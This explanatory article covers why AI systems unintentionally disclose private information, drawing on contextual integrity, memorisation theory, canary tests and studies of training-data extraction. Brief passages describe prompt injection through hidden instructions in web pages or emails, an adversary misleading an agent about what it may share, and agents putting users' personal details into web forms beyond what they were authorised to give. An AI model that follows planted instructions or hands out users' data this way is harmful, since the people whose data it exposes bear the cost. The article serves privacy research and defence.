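# Unintended disclosure by AI systems: why it happens and who is responsible

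## What is an unintended disclosure?

An unintended disclosure happens when an AI system's learned behaviour reveals sensitive information to someone who should not have it, without its designers intending it. A chatbot may give a stranger a private person's phone number. An AI agent writing software for a company may post a confidential screenshot on a public page because that was the quickest way to finish the task. Nobody broke into the system or instructed it to release the information in either case. The behaviour came from training, so explaining these disclosures has to start with how developers train language models and what they connect them to.

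### Models, context and agents

Conventional software follows instructions that programmers wrote. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead learns from examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict what comes next in text. OpenAI's public explainer, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first. Training then slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs, to make better guesses more likely. Because several words could complete the sentence, such as "right", "around" or "back", the trained model gives every possible continuation a probability and picks among them with some randomness.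 The same question can therefore produce different answers.

Developers then refine the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, or reward it for responses that people prefer. Finally, they build it into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other ordinary software.

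Training a model to predict text does not treat private information differently from any other text. If a phone number follows a name on a web page, the model is rewarded for predicting the number correctly. Protecting privacy therefore requires other steps. OpenAI, for instance, filters out sites that aggregate personal information and trains its models to decline requests for private details. Engineers also cannot simply find an unwanted fact in a model's weights and delete it. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, note that even developers struggle to trace how any single piece of data affected a model's weights.

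A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is everything the model receives while it works, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, files, search results and stored notes. It is often more sensitive than the training data, because developers gathered much of that data from the open web, while a user may put a medical letter into the context.

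Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reasons about a goal, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats until it has finished. An agent arranging a meeting might search a mailbox, read a calendar, write to the other party, read the reply and book a room. Each result goes into the model's context and shapes the next step. Some agents also write notes to a file and read them back days later.

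With a chatbot, a company can try to protect privacy with a single check of the answer before the user sees it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, argue that agents have no such single checkpoint. An agent can disclose information in a database query, in the details it gives a tool, in a note that appears in someone else's session, or in a message to another agent. The user may never see any of those steps.

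### What the definition leaves out

An unintended disclosure occurs when an AI system's learned behaviour causes information to reach the wrong recipient. In many privacy failures involving AI products, information reaches the wrong recipient for other reasons.

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. Requests travelled over shared connections. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. A server change on 20 March caused a spike in cancellations. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying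 subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

The fault did not involve the language model and could have occurred in an online shop. Engineers found the faulty code, patched it and added a check that the returned data belonged to the user who had requested it. A model that outputs a phone number without being asked for it can't be patched in the same way, because no particular line of code causes the disclosure.

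A feature that shares data by design also fails the second part of the definition. In 2025 OpenAI let users share a conversation through a link that search engines could find. Users had to opt in and were shown a disclaimer, yet Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). Many of these users presumably did not understand what they were agreeing to, and the harm to them may have been as bad as any a model could cause. But the software did what its designers had specified, and OpenAI could end the exposure at its source by withdrawing the feature. It did so that August, calling the feature a "short-lived experiment", as Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*.

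Theft is harder to separate from unintended disclosure. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual distinction that safety deals with unintentional failures and security with malicious exploitation. Data theft falls under security because the thief intends the data to get out. But attacks on language models often work through learned behaviour. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had written them, because training made it good at following instructions. Such attacks are theft by motive, but they work through the same kind of mechanism as unintended disclosure.

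### Borderline cases

Some disclosures fall between an innocent slip and a response to a planted instruction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for someone's home address, perhaps for a good reason, and the model supplies it from its training data, which its designers did not want it to do. This is an unintended disclosure even though the user asked for the address, because the definition depends on what the designers intended and whether the recipient should have the information. Researchers who use contrived prompts to draw out training text are doing something more deliberate, but their results are still evidence of what the weights contain.

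A similar difficulty arises when a web form asks for a detail that the agent can't find in any source it is allowed to use. The agent can leave the field empty or fill it from other information it has accumulated. *GapLeak* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on recruitment, shopping, travel and healthcare tasks, and found that unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. The forms contained no malicious instructions. The study treats the website as an adversary, but a careless form designer could presumably produce the same result.

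*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) covers a case closer to an attack, in which an adversary corresponds with a trustworthy agent and words questions to mislead it about what it may share. The paper's broad view of disclosure includes repeating a secret word for word, paraphrasing it, confirming or denying it, and editing a document in a way that reveals it.

A model can disclose a secret without any visible sign in its answers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to keep secret, then set them ordinary, unrelated tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but their answers to the ordinary tasks still carried traces of it. The researchers detected these traces with a small decoder model, which they had trained on answers produced with secret numbers they chose themselves.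 The decoder recovered two-digit secrets every time from two of the eight models. It recovered complete four-digit secrets 82% of the time from the leakiest model, Claude Opus 4.6, but got nothing usable from two others. The proposed explanation is that a model systematically avoids a value it has to protect, and this avoidance leaves a pattern.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the model's instructions single out the value to protect. It is a borderline case of unintended disclosure because a casual reader of the answers would learn nothing, so the leak harms nobody until someone builds a decoder.

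There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but a reasonable test is how much the disclosure depended on an outsider's trickery. The system's own behaviour explains the disclosure if an ordinary question or form was enough to cause it, while the attacker's actions explain most of it if it took a planted command.

### Where the information comes from

Leaked information can come from a model's weights. A model may have memorised a passage, meaning that its weights encode that specific training sequence and give it an unusually high probability. OpenAI writes that its models do not keep copies of their training data. King and Saade point out that models have nonetheless reproduced training text verbatim, though a model will not necessarily ever output a given fact from its training data.

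The disclosed information can also come from the model's context, as when an assistant quotes a private email to the wrong correspondent. The model need not have memorised anything in this case. It has a good reason to have access to the sensitive text, but sends it to someone who should not receive it.

The disclosed information may also not have existed in that form until someone inferred it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, another guest says that he was the priest's first penitent. Neither remark reveals much alone, but anyone who hears both knows who the murderer is. Language models can draw such conclusions at scale, and they can also supply the clues. *InferPriv* (2026) investigates whether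 assistants leave cues in everyday messages that a recipient could use to infer a sensitive fact about the user, with no attacker involved.

An output alone does not always show where the information came from. A model that states someone's birthplace correctly may have memorised it or guessed it from other facts. The source matters because the remedies differ. For example, removing a record from the training data does not stop a model from disclosing a letter it reads in the user's mailbox.

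Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks from an agent's context, inference of personal attributes, or the gathering of scattered facts about a person.

### Who is the wrong recipient?

The first part of the definition needs a standard for who should have a piece of information. For this, most research on language models has borrowed contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, meaning flow that follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and treats secrecy as only a special case. Marking some facts as secret and others as public does not work, since patients tell doctors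 things they would never tell a colleague.

To judge a flow, one has to specify five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information travels

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these parameters. Examples include "with consent", "in confidence", "required by law" and "in exchange for payment". The description becomes ambiguous if any parameter is left out.

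Suppose a woman with epilepsy has an AI assistant that can read her mail, calendar and medical letters. She gives it three jobs. In each, she is the subject, the assistant sends messages on her behalf, and the information it might disclose is her diagnosis.

She first asks the assistant to register her with a new neurologist. The assistant shares the diagnosis in confidence and for treatment, which fits the norms of healthcare. Leaving it out would be a mistake.

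Next she asks the assistant to tell her manager that she will be away on Thursday morning, and it writes that she has an epilepsy check-up. The message breaches the norms of the workplace because the manager needed to know about the absence but was not entitled to the reason. If she had asked for a change to her night shifts on medical grounds and agreed to give the reason, the same words to the same manager could have been appropriate, even though only the transmission principle would have changed.

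Finally, she asks it to book a holiday. The travel agent's form has a box for medical conditions, and the assistant fills it in. This looks like another breach, since selling a ticket does not require a diagnosis, though less clearly so because some travellers need help on the journey. Even for them, a narrower disclosure, such as a request for airport assistance, would usually be enough.

A filter that searched for the word "epilepsy" would treat all three messages alike. Checking content alone cannot catch a disclosure that is wrong only because of where it goes, as Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) show in *Loose Lips* with the example of a physician and a bank loan officer. Agents make this problem more serious because one assistant with one store of documents now serves settings that people used to keep apart. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies moving information from one setting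 into another as a distinct privacy risk.

Contextual integrity does not settle every case. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* distinguishes information flows that follow norms, flows that breach them, and flows that no norm covers. A breach is only presumed wrong, and judging it requires considering who gains and loses, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine, but controlling an epidemic may justify sharing what a patient would rather keep private. Much of what AI agents do probably falls outside existing norms, because people have had little time to form expectations about what one person's assistant may tell another's.

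Nissenbaum also concedes that critics may be right to see established norms as the preferences of the powerful. She now thinks the theory may need a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information. Strictly speaking, the theory covers only information about people. A confidential product plan has no data subject, but one can still ask who sent it, to whom and on what terms.

### Unintended does not mean unforeseeable

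A disclosure is unintended if the system's designers did not aim for it, even if they expected it might happen. OpenAI tells the public that its training data may incidentally include personal information, and that ChatGPT's answers may sometimes include details about people who appear many times on the public internet. It also removes duplicate content specifically to reduce the risk that its models will repeat training data, so it has anticipated this kind of disclosure. Developers also anticipate disclosure of information in a model's context. Fairoze and colleagues note that evaluations of leading models now report how well a model keeps to the information relevant to a request.

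The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A developer may know that a small share of conversations will expose somebody's details, but be unable to predict which conversations or whose details. The law often treats such general knowledge as a ground for blame, even when nobody intended the harm.

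## Why does training leave particular people's details in a model?

Training rewards a model for predicting a private person's phone number, just as it does for predicting any other text. But it is not obvious why a model would store the number, because doing so helps it predict only the pages where the number appears, while learning English grammar helps with every page in English.

### How storing a rare string lowers the loss

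Developers measure a model's errors with the loss. For each token, which is a word or a piece of one, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is high, and it grows as the probability falls. Training repeatedly takes a batch of documents, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

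Suppose a page gives a name followed by a random ten-digit phone number. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like can predict that digits are coming but not which ones, so it gives each digit a probability of one in ten. The loss, measured in bits (using base-2 logarithms), is then about 3.3 bits per digit, or about 33 bits for the whole number. If the weights shift so that each correct digit gets a probability of 90%, the total loss falls to about 1.5 bits. Because the digits are random, general knowledge can't produce that reduction, so it has to come from information about this particular number.

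Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much information of this kind weights can hold. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits each trained model saved in encoding the strings. The total grew with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). At that rate, the phone number would use the capacity of about nine parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 870 million such numbers if it stored nothing else.

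This calculation is only an illustration. A network does not set aside nine weights for each phone number, a useful memory also has to link the number to a name, and the models in the capacity experiment had at most about 20 million parameters. Still, the calculation suggests that a model has enough space to store some phone numbers.

A model can store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. That is roughly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity, so it cannot keep anything close to a full copy of most documents. When they trained models on larger and larger sets of ordinary text without duplicates, the models eventually completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never processed. But this result describes the average passage,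 and privacy depends on the passages that are exceptions to it.

Models tend to learn patterns shared by many documents first, because learning one reduces the loss on all of those documents. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't learn such a pattern. They invented many job applicants, used a hidden rule to compute a "portal number" from details in each application, and fine-tuned models to produce the numbers. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorised almost none of the numbers. When it was too hard to learn, the models could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and ID, and memorisation rose. A phone number resembles the hard version of this task, since nothing else in a document predicts it.

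### Canaries and exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "unintended memorization" for a model's retention of training data that is irrelevant to its task and cannot make it more accurate. A model may give a phrase a high probability without having memorized it. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of random words, whichever of the two was in its training data. A fair test therefore has to compare a secret with alternatives that were equally likely beforehand.

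The researchers therefore made up their own secrets, called canaries. One was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". They drew the nine digits at random, added the sentence to the training data and trained a model. They then calculated the probability that the model gave to each of the billion sentences they could have inserted instead. The canary's rank is its position in that list, counting from the most probable. They defined its exposure as:

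exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the model contains no trace of the canary, the canary's exposure is typically about 1. Each further point halves the number of candidates that someone with access to the model would have to try. In a list of a billion candidates, a canary that comes first has the highest possible exposure, about 30. The inserted number came first in this experiment, with a probability about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

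A model can memorise a secret before it overfits, which is when further training improves it on its training text but makes it worse on new text. Carlini and colleagues let a model overfit and found that its loss on new text was lowest after ten passes through the data. Exposure climbed quickly up to that point and then stopped rising, with the canary already ranked first. A developer who stopped training at the ideal moment would therefore have released a model that contained the secret. Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and dropout, did not measurably help.

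The model was also too small to store all of its training text. The researchers compressed its weights to about 0.6 megabytes, roughly a third of the size of the compressed text, and the canary still ranked first.

In the same study, the researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and recovered three real credit card or social security numbers. They also trained Smart Compose, Google's commercial tool for completing sentences in emails, on over a billion sequences. A canary that appeared once left no detectable trace, and even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the researchers' search methods to find it. A rare secret is evidently much safer in a huge dataset than in a small one, at least with the relatively small networks of 2018.

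### Does accuracy require memorisation?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for many kinds of data, even a better training method could not remove memorisation without making the model less accurate. In such data, a few types of example are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover numerous species, angles and backgrounds, and some combinations will appear only once in a dataset.

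A learning algorithm cannot determine from one example whether that example belongs to a rare type that will appear again or is an outlier that will not. In a dataset of n examples, types with a frequency of around 1 in n often appear exactly once, and together they can make up a substantial share of future cases. An algorithm that ignores every one-off example will get those cases wrong. To get them right, it has to fit the one-off examples, including the outliers.

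Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong)

The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. If α stands for a type's frequency and E for the average over the frequencies that types may have, then:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

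Feldman considers a case with 50,000 possible types and 50,000 examples, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples appear only once. An algorithm that could not fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum, which is about 15% if there are ten possible labels. If the data had no types with a frequency near 1 in n, τ₁ would be negligible and memorising one-off examples would barely reduce the error rate.

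One objection to applying this argument to personal data is that knowing one person's phone number does not help to predict anyone else's. Feldman's model instead memorises labels, such as "bird" for an odd photograph, which help with later photographs of the same kind.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. It uses a set of hidden reference strings, each with d random bits. A training example identifies one of the strings and gives its beginning, cut off at a random point and with some bits copied wrongly. The model has to predict the next bit.

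Suppose the training data include only one example from a particular string. A later question could concern any bit of that string, so an accurate model needs to retain everything the example contained. The copying errors are useless for prediction, but nobody can identify them from a single copy, so the model has to retain them too. The researchers proved the following for any training algorithm whose accuracy is close to the best possible:

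I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left-hand side is the amount of information the model M carries about its training data X, beyond what someone could work out from the true distribution P. The right-hand side means this amount grows at least in proportion to nd, the size of the entire dataset. In the text-like task, a model with close to the best possible accuracy must encode nearly everything about a large group of its training examples.

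By analogy, a web page might give someone's job, home town and phone number. Later text may depend on the job and never on the phone number, but an algorithm that has processed only this page has no evidence of which detail will matter.

The analogy has limits. The proof assumes that knowing one string gives no information about another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. The guarantee also weakens when there is enough data for every string to appear more than once. The theorem covers what information a model contains, not how much of it anyone can extract, although the researchers did recover from simple classifiers over 97% of the bits of examples that appeared only once in training. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such results carry over to typical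 datasets.

Later theory has mostly extended the case for memorisation. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) derives a similar requirement for other problems where the algorithm gets only one relevant example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare items it has memorised to handle cases that were not in its training data.

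The long-tail argument is better read as an explanation of why methods that produce accurate models also tend to memorise. It doesn't prove that a model needs any particular phone number. Its theorems apply to an algorithm that can't tell useful details from useless ones, whereas a developer knows in advance that almost no future text will depend on a stranger's number. Experimental evidence also suggests that models can do without much of what they memorise. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning that discouraged a model from fitting details absent from the rest of the data. This removed most of the memorisation they could measure and reduced performance only slightly.

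### What makes a string more likely to stick

Repetition is the cause with the longest record of evidence. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web addresses that were repeated different numbers of times in a single training document. The largest version of GPT-2 had completely memorised an address after 33 repetitions, and smaller versions memorised much less. Later work on other models found that the chance of memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred.

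Copies need not be identical to contribute to memorisation. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 80% as much as an exact copy. This matters for personal data because directories and data brokers often republish the same details in slightly different layouts.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counted how often passages that models copied had appeared in their training data. For Comma, a model trained on a public collection called the Common Pile, half of the passages copied without a prompt appeared in full only once. But the first 50 tokens were unique in only 18% of cases, and in 40% they appeared at least 100 times. Much of the text that appeared in full only once therefore began with wording found elsewhere in the data.

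How often a sequence is repeated only partly determines whether a model memorises it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters memorised some rare sequences but failed to reproduce exactly others that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Many of the rare sequences were easy to complete anyway, and many of the failed reproductions were wrong only in unimportant characters.

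Researchers disagree about whether a model can memorise text from a single appearance. Huang, Yang and Potts, in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), worked with Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They inserted new sequences into the training data, continued the training and concluded that word-for-word memorisation takes a fair amount of repetition. Pythia could have reconstructed some of the rare text it seemed to have memorised, such as an ordered list of numbers. They considered it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters could memorise an arbitrary sequence from one appearance in ordinary training, where each update averages over about a thousand sequences and any one of them has little influence.

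Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, using a more forgiving test. They selected complex sequences that a model had processed once and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one, so near misses counted as partial success. Even by this measure, the model could not closely reproduce the vast majority of sequences, but some persisted through much of the remaining training. These could vanish from the output of one saved version of the model and reappear in a later one without further exposure. Small random changes to the weights could also bring them back. The researchers call these latent memories, and a check of the finished model may miss them.

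The samples printed in that paper include a chat-room bot's stock reply and a blog's legal disclaimer. Both look like text that recurs elsewhere in slightly different wording, which could explain why the model retained them. The researchers repeated their analysis without sequences that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but this would not exclude every near-duplicate.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for how rare text survives training. Every training document pushes the model's weights in some direction. The researchers compared the direction that would improve a model's prediction of a given sequence with the pushes from that sequence and from the other data. For memorised sequences that appeared more than five times, the other data tended to push the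 opposite way, so the model needed repeated exposure to avoid losing them. For memorised sequences that appeared five times or fewer, the other data hardly pushed in either direction. Rare text may therefore last because little in later training interferes with it. The study covers only 32 sequences of each kind and relies on simulated training updates, so this mechanism is plausible but not yet established.

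Training a model on a long passage once probably leaves that passage in the weights only occasionally. It is less clear whether this holds for a phone number, because these experiments required a model to continue a text for at least 32 tokens, and a phone number is much shorter.

Duan and colleagues also found that simple, repetitive text needs fewer copies than complex text before a model memorises it. They measured complexity by how little a standard compression program could shrink a sequence. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measured it from a model's internal representation of the text, and also found that complexity reduces memorisation in sufficiently large models with moderate repetition. The trend reversed in small models. Personal details are often both rare and hard to predict, which makes them somewhat less likely to be memorised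 but doesn't rule it out.

Larger models generally memorise more in the main stage of training, as expected if capacity grows with the number of parameters. The evidence on when models memorise is more complicated. Eichin and colleagues found that within the first 1% of training, Pythia's loss on sequences it would eventually memorise had separated from its loss on comparable sequences. Huang and colleagues found that later versions of a model memorise newly inserted text more readily than earlier ones. These findings are compatible because the first concerns when memorisation begins and the second concerns how easily a model memorises new text at a given stage. A developer therefore could not avoid memorisation by showing sensitive documents to a model only at the beginning or only at the end of training.

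### Fine-tuning on private data

A hospital or company that fine-tunes a model on its own records usually has far less data than the web provides and often trains on the same records several times, so each record has more influence on the weights. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation in fine-tuning increased as they reduced the number of examples, raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or trained for longer.

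Developers commonly decide when to stop training by watching the loss on a held-out set of examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed an experiment to show why this is a poor guide to privacy. They mixed ordinary job applications with a small number of examples that asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the application, so a model could answer only by memorising it. When the researchers trained on these examples alone, the held-out loss reached its lowest point after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary applications kept the held-out loss falling for several more passes, and the model saw the favourite numbers again on each pass. When the favourite-number examples made up 1% of the data, the smallest share tested, the model memorised the numbers far more strongly than when it trained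 on them alone.

Real documents have the same structure. The researchers fine-tuned models on student essays that contained names, email addresses and phone numbers, and memorisation of these details rose from the start. Most of an essay is learnable English, so the average loss can look good while the model memorises the author's phone number. Carlini and colleagues had also found memorisation at the ideal stopping point, but in their run exposure did not rise after that. In the newer experiments it usually kept rising until training had run for about ten times the ideal length.

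*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is safer never to train a model to produce personal details. The study used 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, and the models' task was to write a follow-up plan from a patient's record. Names appeared in the record but never in the plan. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models the 50 tokens that preceded a name in a real record and let them continue the text.

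Some models did become more likely to reproduce names after fine-tuning. One test counted any name from the dataset, even if it belonged to another patient. In that test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, produced 945 names before fine-tuning and 4,803 after. The number of different names rose from 558 to 1,236. Results for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters were mixed. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave the correct name 51 times before fine-tuning and 40 times after.

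The score before fine-tuning shows how hard such results are to interpret. The original Gemma model could hardly have memorised the records, because they were private. Presumably it guessed common names or picked up clues from the preceding text. Only the increase after fine-tuning is good evidence of memorisation, and it was far from universal. The effect of model size was also unclear in experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, once they stopped training at the ideal point.

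Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. They suspect that the surrounding text and a detail's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared sequences that a model had learned in similar ways and found that the memorised ones usually shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data, though Enron emails were an exception for one model. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others.

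If overlap matters, one person's data can affect whether a model discloses another's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on it. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

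In one experiment, researchers trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the next on two tenths, and so on. Adding addresses made the existing ones easier to extract. The model trained on the full set revealed up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained only on that tenth. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the earlier ones than the model trained on fewer.

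Email addresses could also surface long after the model had processed them. In some settings, the researchers could extract up to a third of the memorised addresses only after further training on other people's data. This happened mostly because the later data shared fragments with the addresses, such as a first name. When the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text containing the names in 177 of these addresses, all but 10 failed to appear. The effect may be weaker for random digits such as phone numbers, because an email address often consists of a name and a familiar domain, which makes it easier to piece together. The researchers did not test other kinds of personal data.

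Removing one person's details from the training data may also make another person's easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts now produced new ones, and this stopped only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Random variation between training runs did not account for the new addresses, because five models retrained on the complete data revealed fewer additional ones. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. The newly exposed addresses already had unusually high probabilities in the first model, which suggests that they had been close to extraction from the start.

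## How much memorised text can be drawn out of a model, and how is that known?

A model can memorise a sequence without reproducing it when prompted. Getting a model to reproduce a memorised sequence in its output is called extraction. The email addresses that Borkar and colleagues newly exposed already had high probabilities in their first model, although no prompt had extracted them from it. Estimates of how much can be extracted range from about 1% of the email addresses in one test to nearly all of a novel in another, partly because researchers test in very different ways.

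### The standard test

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which AI companies also use in their reports on new models. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and records, as a yes or no, whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model typically runs with greedy decoding, which means it always outputs the most probable next token.

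Chatbots usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a yes or no does not tell a developer how often users would receive the passage. For that, one needs the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Here q₁ is the probability that the model gives to the correct first token, q₂ the probability it gives to the correct second token once the first is in place, and so on. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.95, then q is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The model will produce the whole passage in about 7.7% of attempts. The probability that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is:

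1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This comes to about 55% for 10 attempts and 99.97% for 100.

Greedy decoding would also reproduce this passage, because the correct token is the most probable one at every step. But suppose that at one step the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and a different token has 0.5. Greedy decoding will choose the wrong token every time, and the standard test will count the passage as not extractable. With random sampling, the passage still appears in about 3.2% of attempts, so 100 attempts have a 96% chance of producing it at least once.

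*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) turned this idea into a definition. A passage is extractable, for a stated number of attempts n and probability p, if n attempts will produce it at least once with probability p or more. The standard test is the special case in which both n and p equal 1.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, gave the exact continuation of one passage a probability of 0.1431, so it would produce that text about one time in seven. Greedy decoding missed it because a close variant was slightly more probable. Counting that variant and one other raises the total probability to about 0.36. In a sample of Wikipedia text, allowing small differences raised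 the share of sequences extractable from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Whether an inexact copy should count as memorised depends on the kind of text. A page of a novel is still recognisable with two words changed, but a phone number with one wrong digit may belong to someone else.

### Telling a memory from a good guess

A more serious weakness of the standard test is that a capable model can produce the right continuation without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an absurd case. The researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 thousands of passages and asked it to repeat them. It repeated passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere at the same rate, because it only had to copy the prompt.

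Researchers can make the same mistake. In one published method, they search for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treat success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a well-known saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2 13B. They then used it to get a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

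The researchers' remedy is a matched comparison. Carlini and colleagues had ranked a canary among alternatives that were equally likely beforehand, and a matched comparison applies similar reasoning to text that nobody planted. It works as follows:

1. Select candidates, which are passages that the model trained on or may have trained on.
2. Select controls, which are passages of the same kind and length that cannot have been in the training data.
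3. Score every passage in the same way, for instance by the probability the model gives to its true continuation.
4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, meaning how often the test may label a passage as memorised when the model never trained on it. The scores of the controls then determine the threshold that a candidate has to exceed.

For a candidate s and N controls, the test calculates:

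p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The test labels a candidate s as memorised only if its p-value, p(s), is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, at most four controls may score at least as high as the candidate. If the candidate were new to the model, as the controls are, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it would rarely fall near the top.

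Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended. Their controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and it had to produce the remaining 10 or 50 by greedy decoding.

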